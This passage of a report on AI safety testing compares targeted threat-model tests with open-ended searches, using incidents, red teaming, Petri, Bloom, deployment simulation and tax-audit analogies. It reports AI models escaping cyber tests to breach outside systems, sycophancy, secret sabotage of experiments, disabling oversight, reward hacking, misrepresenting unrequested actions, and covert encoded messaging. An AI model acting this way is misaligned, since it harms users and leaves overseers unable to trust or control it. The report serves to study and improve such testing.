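But the tests did have a gap, which OpenAI has since filled. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the incident and placed tempting targets nearby, so that a model could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, pursued those targets in 56% of the runs that simulated the original test, while Astra never did. Sol's result suggests that such a test could have given a clear warning before July. Astra's result is encouraging but harder to interpret, because a capable model might recognise that the targets were planted.

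Infosecurity Magazine also covered Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had escaped testing and breached three companies. If two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had the same kind of failure, companies probably share a weakness in how they run cyber tests.

### GPT-4o's sycophancy

On 24 April 2025, nine days after publishing its new framework, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when it should have disagreed with them. It flattered users and, more seriously, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it supplied.

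OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which rewarded agreement because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Together, the changes weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

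OpenAI then reviewed the combined model before release, but no release test tracked sycophancy. Automated tests of personality and of skills such as mathematics and coding generally looked good. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, but users can be expected to like a model that flatters them. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and here the users weren't malicious.

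OpenAI also had experts talk to the model without a fixed script, a practice it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model felt slightly off, though their concerns were more about tone and style than about sycophancy. All the numbers were good, and OpenAI released the update despite a few testers' unease. It later called that the wrong decision.

Users complained, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The exposure was short but reached a very large number of people, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

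This is the most important disputed placement in the table. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and a rule in OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it. On that evidence, OpenAI knew about the hazard but left it out of its tests. However, a threat model would have to describe how an agreeable chatbot could lead a vulnerable person towards harm, which a rule against flattery doesn't do. If nobody had written that description, a strict reader would call this an unmodeled threat and move it to the bottom row of the table, which is currently empty.

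Both sides can cite the vibe checks. Supporters of broad coverage can say that people without a checklist noticed a problem that every measurement had missed. Supporters of concentrated testing can reply that the warning changed nothing, because nobody had agreed beforehand how to act on an expert's bad feeling. OpenAI has since acted on both points by adding sycophancy to its release tests and committing to block launches based on such impressions, even when the numbers look good.

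### Emotional reliance

OpenAI said in May 2025 that its research on emotional reliance was similarly not yet part of its pre-release checks. In its April 2025 framework, the company mentioned that it studied the "relational capabilities" of its models, including their effects on emotional well-being. A post on its user forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), links to some of that research, including a randomized trial with the MIT Media Lab.

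So researchers had described the hazard and were measuring it, but the people who approved releases had no test for it. This placement is fairly certain.

OpenAI explained the delay by saying that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. The danger therefore grew partly because people used the product differently. A monitor could have tested the model's skills exhaustively and learned little about this change, whereas a survey of what people were asking might have revealed it early. Dealing with emotional reliance is also easy to postpone because it does not happen on a specific date and has no clear count of victims.

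### Sexualized images made with Grok

In early 2026 people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real people into sexualized images without their consent. Many of the images appeared publicly on the social network X.

This was easy to foresee, because people had been making fake sexual images with earlier tools for years. AI companies also routinely tested for related abuses. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent, published months earlier, reports scores for refusing sexual content about minors and exploitative sexual content, and for handling erotic material in pictures that users upload. These tests were for another company's product and mostly covered written answers, so they are evidence that the industry knew about this kind of harm, but not that xAI tested for it.

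Lists of severe hazards tend to measure severity in a way that leaves out such images, because the harm falls on many victims separately and doesn't resemble an attack that kills thousands of people. The case therefore probably fits under "considered and left out", but that depends on what xAI tested before it released the image tool. If xAI tested for this abuse and the tool passed, the case belongs with the Hugging Face break-in. If the tool failed and xAI released it anyway, the testing worked and the decision to release the tool was at fault.

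### Persuasion moves between lists

No incident in the table turns on persuasion, but it is the clearest example of companies disagreeing about what belongs on a list.

In the first version of its framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each from low to critical. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's recent models had risen to "medium" on persuasion by April 2025. OpenAI then dropped the category, so outsiders lost a regular measurement of a skill that was increasing.

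Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi was much more critical. He pointed out that persuasion had not even become a research category and considered its inclusion one of the best features of the first version.

Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind announced a threshold for "harmful manipulation" in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches it if people could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. The company told Axios that it had developed new tests that include human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In a study published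 in March, Google DeepMind (2026) measured people's attitudes before and after they dealt with a model it had explicitly steered towards manipulation, a model it had not explicitly steered, or material that involved no AI.

Google and OpenAI made similar judgements about the hazard of AI manipulation, but only Google lists it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) still labels its manipulation threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate protection against theft for a model that reaches the threshold, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI had also pointed to societal solutions when it removed persuasion from its list.

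If a persuasion disaster happened, the table would list it as "considered and left out" for OpenAI and as "named" for Google DeepMind. A case's classification therefore depends on the company's policy as well as on how foreseeable the danger was.

There is no good reason to link OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its list on 15 April to the sycophantic GPT-4o update nine days later. A test of persuasion measures whether a model can change people's minds, but the problem with the updated model was that it agreed with them too readily. OpenAI also reserves its severe-harm tests for models that might be at the frontier, and it considered this update fairly subtle.

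### What the table can't show

The table includes only cases that became public, which biases the sample. Six of the seven come from OpenAI, which publishes long accounts of its tests and failures. A company that publishes less will look better in a table like this one.

Harms that nobody has modeled are also less likely to be publicised, partly because people more easily recognise a harm as an AI harm when somebody has already described it. If a popular model gave thousands of small firms the same subtly bad advice about their pensions, each firm would probably blame its accountant rather than the model.

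Even a fair sample of this size would prove little. If a third of all AI harms were unmodeled, four harms chosen at random would still include no unmodeled ones about one time in five. Unmodeled threats could therefore be common even though the bottom row is empty.

Hindsight makes the row even emptier, because so much has been written about the dangers of AI that after almost any incident, somebody can find an earlier passage describing something like it. That passage may not have been useful to a tester at the time. A stricter rule would count a hazard as named only if a monitor could have written a test from the description. This rule would probably not change how the two cyber thresholds are classified, but it would make sycophancy much harder to classify.

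Averted harms don't appear in the record, so judging tests by recorded harms can undervalue the ones that worked. Since July 2025 OpenAI has applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent and the GPT-5 models. The record would look the same whether those safeguards stopped somebody from making a weapon or nobody who used the models could have made one anyway.

The classes also differ greatly in severity, so counting cases is misleading. The three thresholds concern dangers that could kill thousands of people, but none of them was itself a harm. The sycophantic update reached a huge number of people for a few days, and most of them probably got nothing worse than bad flattery. An organization that monitors AI only to prevent mass death could accept every failure in the table in order to concentrate on biology and cyberattack, but one concerned with what AI is already doing to people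 would find that unacceptable.

### What each side can claim

Supporters of named hazard domains can argue that no case in this record required testers to imagine a new kind of danger. They can add that the most orderly responses followed written thresholds, while OpenAI carried on despite early signs of both the sycophancy and the break-in. But this record can't show that their lists are nearly complete, because so few cases, chosen this way, couldn't reveal the gaps.

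The best evidence for broad coverage is that three of the four real harms fell outside the usual lists of severe dangers. This supports testing more widely, especially with inexpensive tests for hazards that people have described but that no severe-harm list includes. It is weaker evidence for searching for unknown hazards, because sycophancy was already known, and testing for it would have required only someone with the time to write the test and the authority to delay a launch.

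A mixed design fits the record fairly well, but mostly because of its rules rather than its search budget. OpenAI needed a way to bring its research on emotional reliance into its release tests, as Google DeepMind did with research on manipulation. The testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off needed a named person who was required to answer them. An untargeted reserve could have paid for a sycophancy test, but these seven cases don't indicate how large such a reserve should be.

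## What untargeted testing has found

An untargeted reserve is worth keeping only if testers who look outside the list find things a monitor can use. So far they have found a few unexpected skills, but mostly faults in how models behave, such as promising work and never delivering it. Companies have turned some of these faults into new tests. None of the findings below is a new path to mass death or enormous economic damage, and people still had to work out whether each one was dangerous.

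*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers of GPT-4o's speech noticed it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Getting from this odd behaviour to a recognised threat would take two more steps. Testers would first need to establish a capability by finding out how well the model copies voices and whether a user can make it do so on request. Someone would then have to write a threat model, such as one in which a fraudster phones a bank in a customer's voice.

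### Experts without a script

In October 2022 Microsoft learned of GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released, and asked more than 20 of its specialists in fields such as law, engineering and security to try it. Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, a guide from an association of AI companies, describes this as an open-ended exercise. The specialists used the model without Microsoft safeguards and tried to find as many risks and failures as they could. Microsoft also gave a few national-security experts access to the model and interviewed them.

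Later, as Microsoft built GPT-4 into Bing chat, more than 50 specialists tested the product in weekly rounds. They worked from a list of risks drawn up after the earlier, open-ended exercise, but still found new ones. The earlier exercise may have missed these risks, or the product may have created them. The later exercise also had more than twice as many people. The guide doesn't say how many risks either group found, so it doesn't show whether open-ended or targeted testing worked better.

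OpenAI uses a similar method with outside experts and recruited 41 of them for GPT-4. As Ahmad and colleagues describe it, staff decide which areas to test and whom to invite, based partly on threat models, and choose which version of the model the experts will use. In an exploratory campaign, the experts get open-ended instructions and test the model as they like. They record each exchange that worries them and how serious they think it is. Staff then check whether an existing policy covers the behaviour, decide whether to write a new one if none does, and turn some of the experts' prompts into automated tests.

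Several of the experts' findings led to new work. After the voice imitation, OpenAI built safeguards and tests to detect when GPT-4o departs from its preset voices. GPT-4's testers discovered that it could read and write in codes such as Base64, which makes ordinary text look like random letters and numbers. OpenAI then tested whether one model could encode a message for another to decode. One worry is that two models could exchange messages that a human supervisor wouldn't notice.

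These results support open-ended testing, but it's hard to say how strongly. Ahmad and colleagues say the method takes a lot of time and money, and they don't report how many findings it produced or what share were trivial. Their experts also had some direction, because OpenAI prefers each area of testing to come with questions about who could be harmed and by whom.

*Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) summarises a workshop for the UK government whose participants were more doubtful. They considered red teaming useful for assessing known risks, but listed identifying unknown or chronic risks as one of its key limitations. This was the opinion of a single workshop, and nobody has since published the counts that would show whether it was right.

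### One model sets tasks for another

Experts are expensive, so *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) instead uses a "scientist" model to invent tasks, which a "subject" model then attempts. The same model can fill both roles.

The scientist receives a sample of earlier tasks, the first of which were trivial, such as repeating a greeting. It writes a new task as a short program with instructions and a way to score the answer, then tries the task on the subject and revises it. GPT-4o compares the revised task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it unless it is "interestingly new". The subject attempts each task several times, and the system records a capability if the subject usually succeeds or a failure if it usually doesn't.

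With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, which the researchers sorted into 25 groups, including puzzles, programming and legal interpretation. The run cost $450, or about 34 cents for each task it kept. Survey reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks they saw clear and valid. If that rate holds for the whole collection, about 100 of the 1,330 tasks were unclear or invalid.

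The scoring also contained errors. Lu and colleagues measured how well the system agreed with people using F1, which combines the share of reported successes that were real with the share of real successes that were reported. The score was 0.86 out of 1, and the system passed wrong answers more often than it failed right ones, so at least one in seven of its reported successes was probably wrong. Agreement was worst on the hardest tasks, where a surprising new skill would be most likely to appear.

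Some results were unexpected. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers couldn't find online. But when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it didn't make the replacement.

One of the successes that Lu and colleagues highlight is doubtful. GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from its front, side and top views. On a natural reading, the views were inconsistent, because the front view was seven units tall (a square of four with a triangle of three on top) and the side view was five. GPT-4o described a pyramid three units high and gave a total height of five, and they present this as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

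No human had asked for any of these tasks, so the method produces findings without a threat model. But the highlighted findings have no obvious connection to serious harm. Lu and colleagues suggest the method could reveal, for instance, a new way around a model's safeguards, but it has not yet done so.

They also point out that about a fifth of the scientist's proposals still counted as new after 5,000 rounds, which suggests that it hadn't found all of GPT-4o's abilities. But it may be easier to invent new tasks than to find new skills, since a model can write many puzzles on different subjects that all test the same kind of reasoning.

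The experiments used models from 2024 and covered only text tasks with a single reply. A stronger scientist model might find more today, particularly if the subject model could use tools.

### Petri searches widely, Bloom measures one behaviour

*Petri* (2025) describes a tool Anthropic built for exploring how models behave, rather than what they can do. A researcher first writes a "seed instruction", a short description of a situation to test. In one example, the target model helps a hospital choose treatments and finds a memo saying that managers shut down systems that prefer expensive treatments. The researcher wants to know whether the model will disable its own supervision before recommending one.

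An auditor model then acts out the situation by writing the user's messages and making up the results of any tools the target uses. It can also rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 aspects, such as whether the target deceived the user. Researchers read the transcripts that look most interesting.

The pilot tested 14 target models with 111 seeds. Five models each served as both auditor and judge, producing 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores per target. Some targets lied, undermined supervision or helped with misuse. But people had written the seeds with such behaviour in mind, so the pilot was a broad search for problems they already worried about.

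Researchers already knew that models with powerful tools sometimes report a company's wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. They got ideas about what influences this from transcripts of Petri's broad search, then tested those ideas in targeted, controlled experiments. In one experiment, a company was dumping clean water into the ocean, which according to its documents was safe but might look bad. Surprisingly, some models still tried to report it, perhaps because the documents read like a story about a cover-up.

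The second version added 70 seeds, including situations in which several models could collude, for a total of 181. It also included changes meant to make the situations more realistic, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. On Claude models, these changes reduced open remarks about being in a test by a median of 47.3%, according to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026).

But making the tests more realistic also made the scores harder to interpret. Researchers had placed the temptations later in the conversation and surrounded them with dull material, and several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Some had apparently missed the temptation, so a lower score can mean that a model behaves better or that the temptation was too well hidden.

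Reading transcripts also revealed a pattern that no single score measured, in which Grok 4 would do something nobody had asked for and then misrepresent it when questioned. It did this more often than any other model in the comparison.

Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because the mix of situations it tests is "largely arbitrary". Suppose 10 of the 181 situations give a model a chance to lie, and it lies in all 10, for an overall rate of 5.5%. Adding 50 similar situations in which it also lies would raise the rate to 26%, although the model hasn't changed.

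*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for measuring one chosen behaviour. A researcher describes the behaviour, and the tool generates situations and measures how often and how severely it appears. The first benchmarks covered 16 models and four behaviours: encouraging delusions, carrying out sabotage when instructed, self-preservation, and bias in the model's own favour. Anthropic ran 100 simulated cases for each behaviour three times and reported the share in which the behaviour scored at least 7 out of 10.

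Petri's original 111 seeds, divided evenly among its 36 scores, would provide about three situations for each, while Bloom uses 100 for a single behaviour. Monitors can sensibly use Petri to find a behaviour and Bloom to measure how common it is. Bloom can't search for behaviours because a researcher has to name one first.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), applies Petri to newer models that act with little supervision. The researchers imagined situations where a failure could do harm, ran them with Petri and read the transcripts. When they found a convincing failure, they repeated the situation 20 times with each model to estimate how often the failure occurred.

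In one fictional case, a model working as a research assistant objects to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in 8. The other eleven models together interfered secretly in only 1 of 220 runs, but many interfered openly. Gemini's output in 12 of its 20 runs also included a remark that the situation might be a test, so it could behave differently in real work.

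This finding is serious, but it doesn't establish how the models rank. Lynch and colleagues refined the situation using a few models, including Gemini, and another version might have led a different model to interfere. Twenty runs is also a small sample, since a model that secretly interfered one time in ten would still have about a 12% chance of not doing so in any of them.

### What users' conversations reveal

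Tests begin with what testers think of, so OpenAI has also searched for failures in real usage. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method in which judge models read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it. Without being given a list of failures to look for, the models find conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, consider whether ChatGPT caused this, and group the failures they find.

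The judges found specific problems. ChatGPT promised one user that it would work in the background and deliver a result later, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours. When another user made an ambiguous request about a spreadsheet, it gave them code that deleted whole rows. It told somebody who had just felt an earthquake that there was no evidence of one nearby.

Sheahan reports that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. Selecting these conversations for review makes the search for violations modestly more efficient. If 1% of other conversations contained a violation, a reviewer would find about 20 in 1,000 conversations where the user's mood worsened, compared with 10 in 1,000 others. Sheahan doesn't say what share of the judges' warnings about real conversations were false.

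The method sometimes finds a problem by luck. In one conversation, a user wanted help rewriting a message that asked somebody for a gift card, possibly as part of a romance scam. The message described its sender's distress, and the system selected the conversation because it misclassified that distress as the user's own. A judge noticed the possible scam only after the conversation had been selected.

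A more serious weakness is that the search starts from unhappy users. Sheahan says the judges also found some problems that users didn't seem to notice, but only in conversations where the mood had already worsened. A search for worsening moods could easily have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, because many users probably enjoyed it.

This method also finds failures only after people have met them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use old conversations to test a model that OpenAI hasn't released yet:

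1. They draw a random sample of recent conversations and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.
4. The researchers add any important new kinds to their list and measure how often each kind on the list occurs.
5. After release, they repeat the measurement on real conversations to check their predictions.

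The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the simulation had predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For the categories where a comparison was possible, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual test of deliberately difficult prompts.

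For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that nothing would change was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but in 8 of the 11 where the rate changed substantially.

These figures concern forecasts of misbehaviour that was already on the list. The main evidence that the audit can discover something new comes from "calculator hacking", GPT-5.1's learned habit of using its web search tool as a calculator. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards in training without doing what its developers wanted. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have revealed the habit before release, but they already knew about it when they checked.

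Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned the same habit. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the error probably came from simulated tools that didn't behave like the real ones. Such errors also make discovery harder. An auditor who reads 100,000 simulated replies would see about two cases instead of 35, and could easily overlook a habit that nobody had named.

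The study also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and software that other companies build on OpenAI's models, so the sample excludes some of the most consequential uses.

Outsiders can't usually see private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these chats and measured how often 19 kinds of failure occurred. For three of the models, the predicted rates were on average within a factor of about three of the real ones. The sample was large enough to have a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a failure that occurs three times in 100,000 conversations. At that rate, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day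 would produce about 3,000 such failures daily.

WildChat was much less useful for failures involving tools and longer tasks, where the errors were about 37 times as large. Its conversations are short and old, and 3% of those sampled contain only a greeting.

For such models, real use may reveal more. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff who tried a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added supervision before restoring limited access. Staff use was an effective way to find these failures, but they happened during real work, although only inside one company.

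### Hidden targets

A search can have a target even without a written threat model. Someone chooses where it starts and what counts as a bad result, and those choices may limit it to finding variants of what they already had in mind.

With Petri, this is partly deliberate. Anthropic says current models are poor at inventing realistic situations, so people have to supply the ideas. Its researchers brainstorm widely and draw on real incidents, other safety research and talks with colleagues. These are good sources, but the lists of named hazards come from them too. Anthropic also suggests naming the behaviour in the seed, which can make the auditor more reliable but may lead it to push the target towards that behaviour.

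Replacing people with a model changes the bias but doesn't remove it, because the skills a search finds depend on which model runs it. When Lu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist instead of GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 new tasks for the same subject, and many were more abstract, such as designing a language for creatures that navigate by echo. Repeated runs with GPT-4o gave similar collections, which is good for reliability but suggests that rerunning the same scientist won't broaden the search much.

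Scoring can be even more restrictive. The Frontier Model Forum describes how Google DeepMind had one model write questions to make another, a version of Gopher, misbehave. About 500,000 questions drew offensive replies, but a reply counted only if a scoring model classified it as offensive, so all of them are examples of a harm that the scoring model's makers had already defined.

Judge models can be biased too. In Anthropic's pilot, GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as better behaved than other judges did. Sheahan and Carroll gave GPT-5.4 replies by 15 models to 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked it to report anything it judged misaligned, without giving it a list. Because GPT-5.4 might favour OpenAI's models, they repeated the test with o3, which gave nearly the same ranking. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so it may share the bias.

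The ranking from this unguided judge almost matched one based on Petri, with the two methods agreeing on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs among the 11 models in both. This is surprising because Petri stages dramatic situations, while WildChat consists mostly of ordinary chat. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary chat may reveal a general tendency that also affects behaviour when the stakes are high, or that both scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as inventing facts or following instructions badly. They don't know which explanation is right. If the second is, a model could do well on both and still have a rare, dangerous habit that neither method would detect.

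Hidden targets don't fully determine what a search finds. GPT-4o's testers found the model copying a user's voice, and judges reading ChatGPT conversations found promises of background work, though nobody had told either group to look for these things. A search goes furthest beyond its designers' ideas when some of the material comes from other people, such as users with their own problems or experts following a hunch.

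Monitors could test how wide a range of problems a method can find by training an unusual fault into a model and giving the model to searchers who don't know what the fault is. Gupta and colleagues ran a related test, checking that Bloom could distinguish ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones, but Bloom receives a description of the behaviour beforehand. A blind version would be a much better test of a method meant to find unexpected problems.

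### From an odd result to a recognised threat

The methods differ in how far they get towards a threat that a monitor could act on.

| Method | Where the ideas come from | Example of a finding | How far it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red teaming | Staff choose areas, experts choose questions | GPT-4o copied the user's voice | Odd behaviour or a new skill; experts may also recognise the threat |
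| Automated capability discovery | A model | GPT-4o solved a 17-clue puzzle but failed a simple edit | A skill or a failure, with some scoring errors |
| Petri | Seeds written by people | Models reported harmless acts | Odd behaviour; people judge the danger |
| Bloom | A behaviour chosen by a researcher | Rates for four known behaviours | How common a known behaviour is |
| Reading past conversations | Users whose mood got worse | ChatGPT promised background work | Odd behaviour after users have met it |
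| Simulating a release | Users' earlier conversations | Calculator hacking, in retrospect | Odd behaviour and an estimate of how common it is |

Expert red teaming and Petri come closest to finding a recognised threat, largely because people start with an idea of what could go wrong. Lynch and colleagues go further than most by considering, for each failure, whether a similar situation could arise in real use and whether the model understood what it was doing. They could describe the danger of a model that secretly alters research because they designed the situation around that kind of conflict. Lu and colleagues' scientist started with much less direction, and nobody can say whether any of its 1,330 tasks matters for safety.

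Somebody could review the tasks, but it would take far more effort than producing them. If a specialist needed one working day to decide whether each task suggested a path to severe harm, reviewing them all would take about six years. At five minutes per task, it would take about three weeks, but the specialist would have time only to compare each task with dangers they already knew.

That quick comparison works well for a finding like GPT-4o's imitation of voices, because people have already described how criminals use copied voices. But a sign of an unmodeled threat would match nothing the specialist knew, so they would probably mark it as harmless after five minutes.

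## Evidence from tax audits and software testing

Hardly anyone has run targeted and untargeted AI tests on the same budget and counted the results, so the record doesn't show how well untargeted testing compares. Tax authorities and software engineers have made that comparison for decades. In both fields, checks based on well-founded suspicion find far more problems than random checks, but their results provide little information about the cases nobody suspected.

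### How the IRS chooses returns to audit

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can audit only a small fraction of tax returns, so it looks for those most likely to be wrong. One of its main tools is a statistical formula called the Discriminant Function (DIF), which scores each return. The IRS is more likely to audit a return with a high score, because the audit would probably lead to a significant correction.

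Staff then narrow the choice. *IRS Return Selection* (2015), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the main process that leads to in-person audits of small businesses and self-employed people. In fiscal year 2013, that process flagged about 1.6 million returns, and staff selected about 77,500 of them.

Choosing tax returns to audit on a specific suspicion can work better than using a general score. Tax Notes describes 1,142 audited returns on which people had claimed business losses of at least $100,000. These audits produced an average of $53,183 in extra tax, which was higher than the average for seven of the responsible division's ten in-person audit strategies. Returns of this type had also proved more productive to audit than those the division chose by DIF, the general score. Selecting returns for their large losses resembles using a threat model, since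 it starts from an idea of how people cheat.

In fiscal year 2025 the IRS closed 497,621 audits and recommended $26.8 billion in additional tax, according to the IRS's *Compliance presence*. That averages about $54,000 per audit, but the IRS doesn't collect all the tax it recommends. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that audits brought in $6.5 billion that year, down from roughly $10 billion the year before. The agency had lost about 27% of its audit and collection staff.

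### Why it also audits at random

The IRS also audits people it has no reason to suspect. Its National Research Program (NRP) groups individual returns by income, self-employment and tax credits, then draws a random sample from each group. Examiners check these returns almost line by line. Most ordinary audits are much narrower. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race*, 85% of the individual audits the IRS closed in fiscal year 2022 took place by mail, and such audits typically cover only one or a few items.

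GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) lists three main uses for the random audits: estimating the tax gap (the difference between what people owe and what they pay on time), estimating how much the IRS wrongly pays out in tax credits, and updating the models that select returns for audit. The IRS trains DIF, one of these models, on the random audits and not on the targeted ones. If it used only returns that already looked suspicious, it would have little chance of discovering that some innocent-looking returns were worse.

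Random audits also help the IRS decide where to look. Its estimates for 2014 to 2016 suggest that people misreport about 1% of income when an employer or bank also reports most of it to the IRS, and about 55% when little or none is reported that way. Targeted audits alone couldn't establish this difference, because they cover returns the IRS picked for looking wrong.

Knowledge about tax compliance goes out of date. In 2003, GAO's *Tax Administration* reported that the IRS was still relying on information from its last detailed compliance study, from the late 1980s. The National Research Program (NRP) was meant to fix this, and its first sample, for tax year 2001, contained about 45,000 returns.

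The sample has since shrunk from about 14,200 returns for 2015 to 4,000 for 2021, which is less than 1% of the number of audits the IRS closes in a year. The random audits take up a larger share of staff time because they are so thorough. GAO reports that the IRS blamed declining resources for the cut.

Even the 4,000 aren't all a random sample of taxpayers. Since a redesign that uses AI models to score returns, the IRS draws 1,500 at random from across the population, favouring returns that might reveal new kinds of error. It picks the other 2,500 because auditing them would probably lead to large corrections. Those 2,500 should be informative about rich taxpayers, but the margin of error on an estimate for the whole population would be about three times as wide with 1,500 random returns as with 14,200, if the samples were otherwise alike.

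### Raising revenue and estimating the whole

The IRS runs its targeted and random audits separately. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg et al., 2022) examines whether a single set of audits could serve both purposes. Three of the eight researchers worked at the IRS, which gave the team access to its audit records.

The researchers simulated nine years of audits using NRP returns from 2006 to 2014. Because examiners had already audited every return, they knew what each simulated audit would find. Each year a method could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, and it received the results a year later. It then had to estimate the average correction for all the returns, including those it hadn't chosen.

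The simplest targeted method, called greedy, trains a model to predict the correction on each return and audits the 600 with the highest predictions. The researchers' own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, leaves more to chance:

1. A model predicts the correction for each return.
2. The method sorts the returns into groups with similar predictions.
3. It picks a group at random, with better odds for groups with higher predictions, and then picks a return at random from that group.
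4. Afterwards, it gives each result a weight that depends on how likely the return was to be chosen.

Suppose a low-risk return had a 1 in 100 chance of selection and an audit found $500 owed. It represents 100 similar returns, so it adds $50,000 to the estimated total. A high-risk return with a 1 in 2 chance of selection and $20,000 owed represents only two, so it adds $40,000. This weighting corrects for selecting high-risk returns more often, so the method's estimates are right on average.

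| Method | Tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, most revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, less spread | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Greedy with 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |

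With the same number of audits, the targeted methods all found more than three times as much tax as random audits did. The differences among the targeted methods could be due to chance. But the greedy method's estimate of the average correction was off by 16.4%, and its low spread means most runs were wrong by a similar amount. A tax official who saw only the greedy method's results would have a consistent figure and no sign that it was wrong.

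Making a tenth of the audits random cut this bias to 6.1% with little loss of revenue. Combining bias and spread gives a typical total error of about 10% for this mixture, 15% for fully random audits and at least 25% for Adaptive Bin Sampling. So the mixture's estimates were the most accurate of the five, although biased. Henderson and colleagues still prefer their own method because it guarantees an unbiased estimate, which government agencies often need. A monitor that doesn't need one might reasonably choose the mixture.

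However, the researchers could measure the bias only because they already had the right answer from the random audits. They also warn that the greedy method may do worse in a larger population. In their data, its predictions were often wrong, so it selected many ordinary returns by accident.

### Partition testing against random testing

Software testers face a similar choice. A program may accept billions of inputs, and testers can try only a few. In *partition testing*, they divide the inputs into classes, ideally so that each class would expose a particular kind of fault, and test some inputs from every class. In *random testing*, they draw from all the inputs without regard to class.

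In *An Evaluation of Random Testing* (1984), Duran and Ntafos found in simulations that partition testing often had no large advantage over random testing, though most engineers expected one. In one case, 32 random tests were as likely to reveal a failure as 25 partition tests spread over 25 classes. Random testing would therefore cost less if planning the classes made each partition test over 28% more expensive than a random test.

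Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, tried to find out why. If a share θ of inputs makes the program fail, *n* random tests reveal at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ. For partition testing, the same formula applies within each class, using that class's own failure rate and number of tests.

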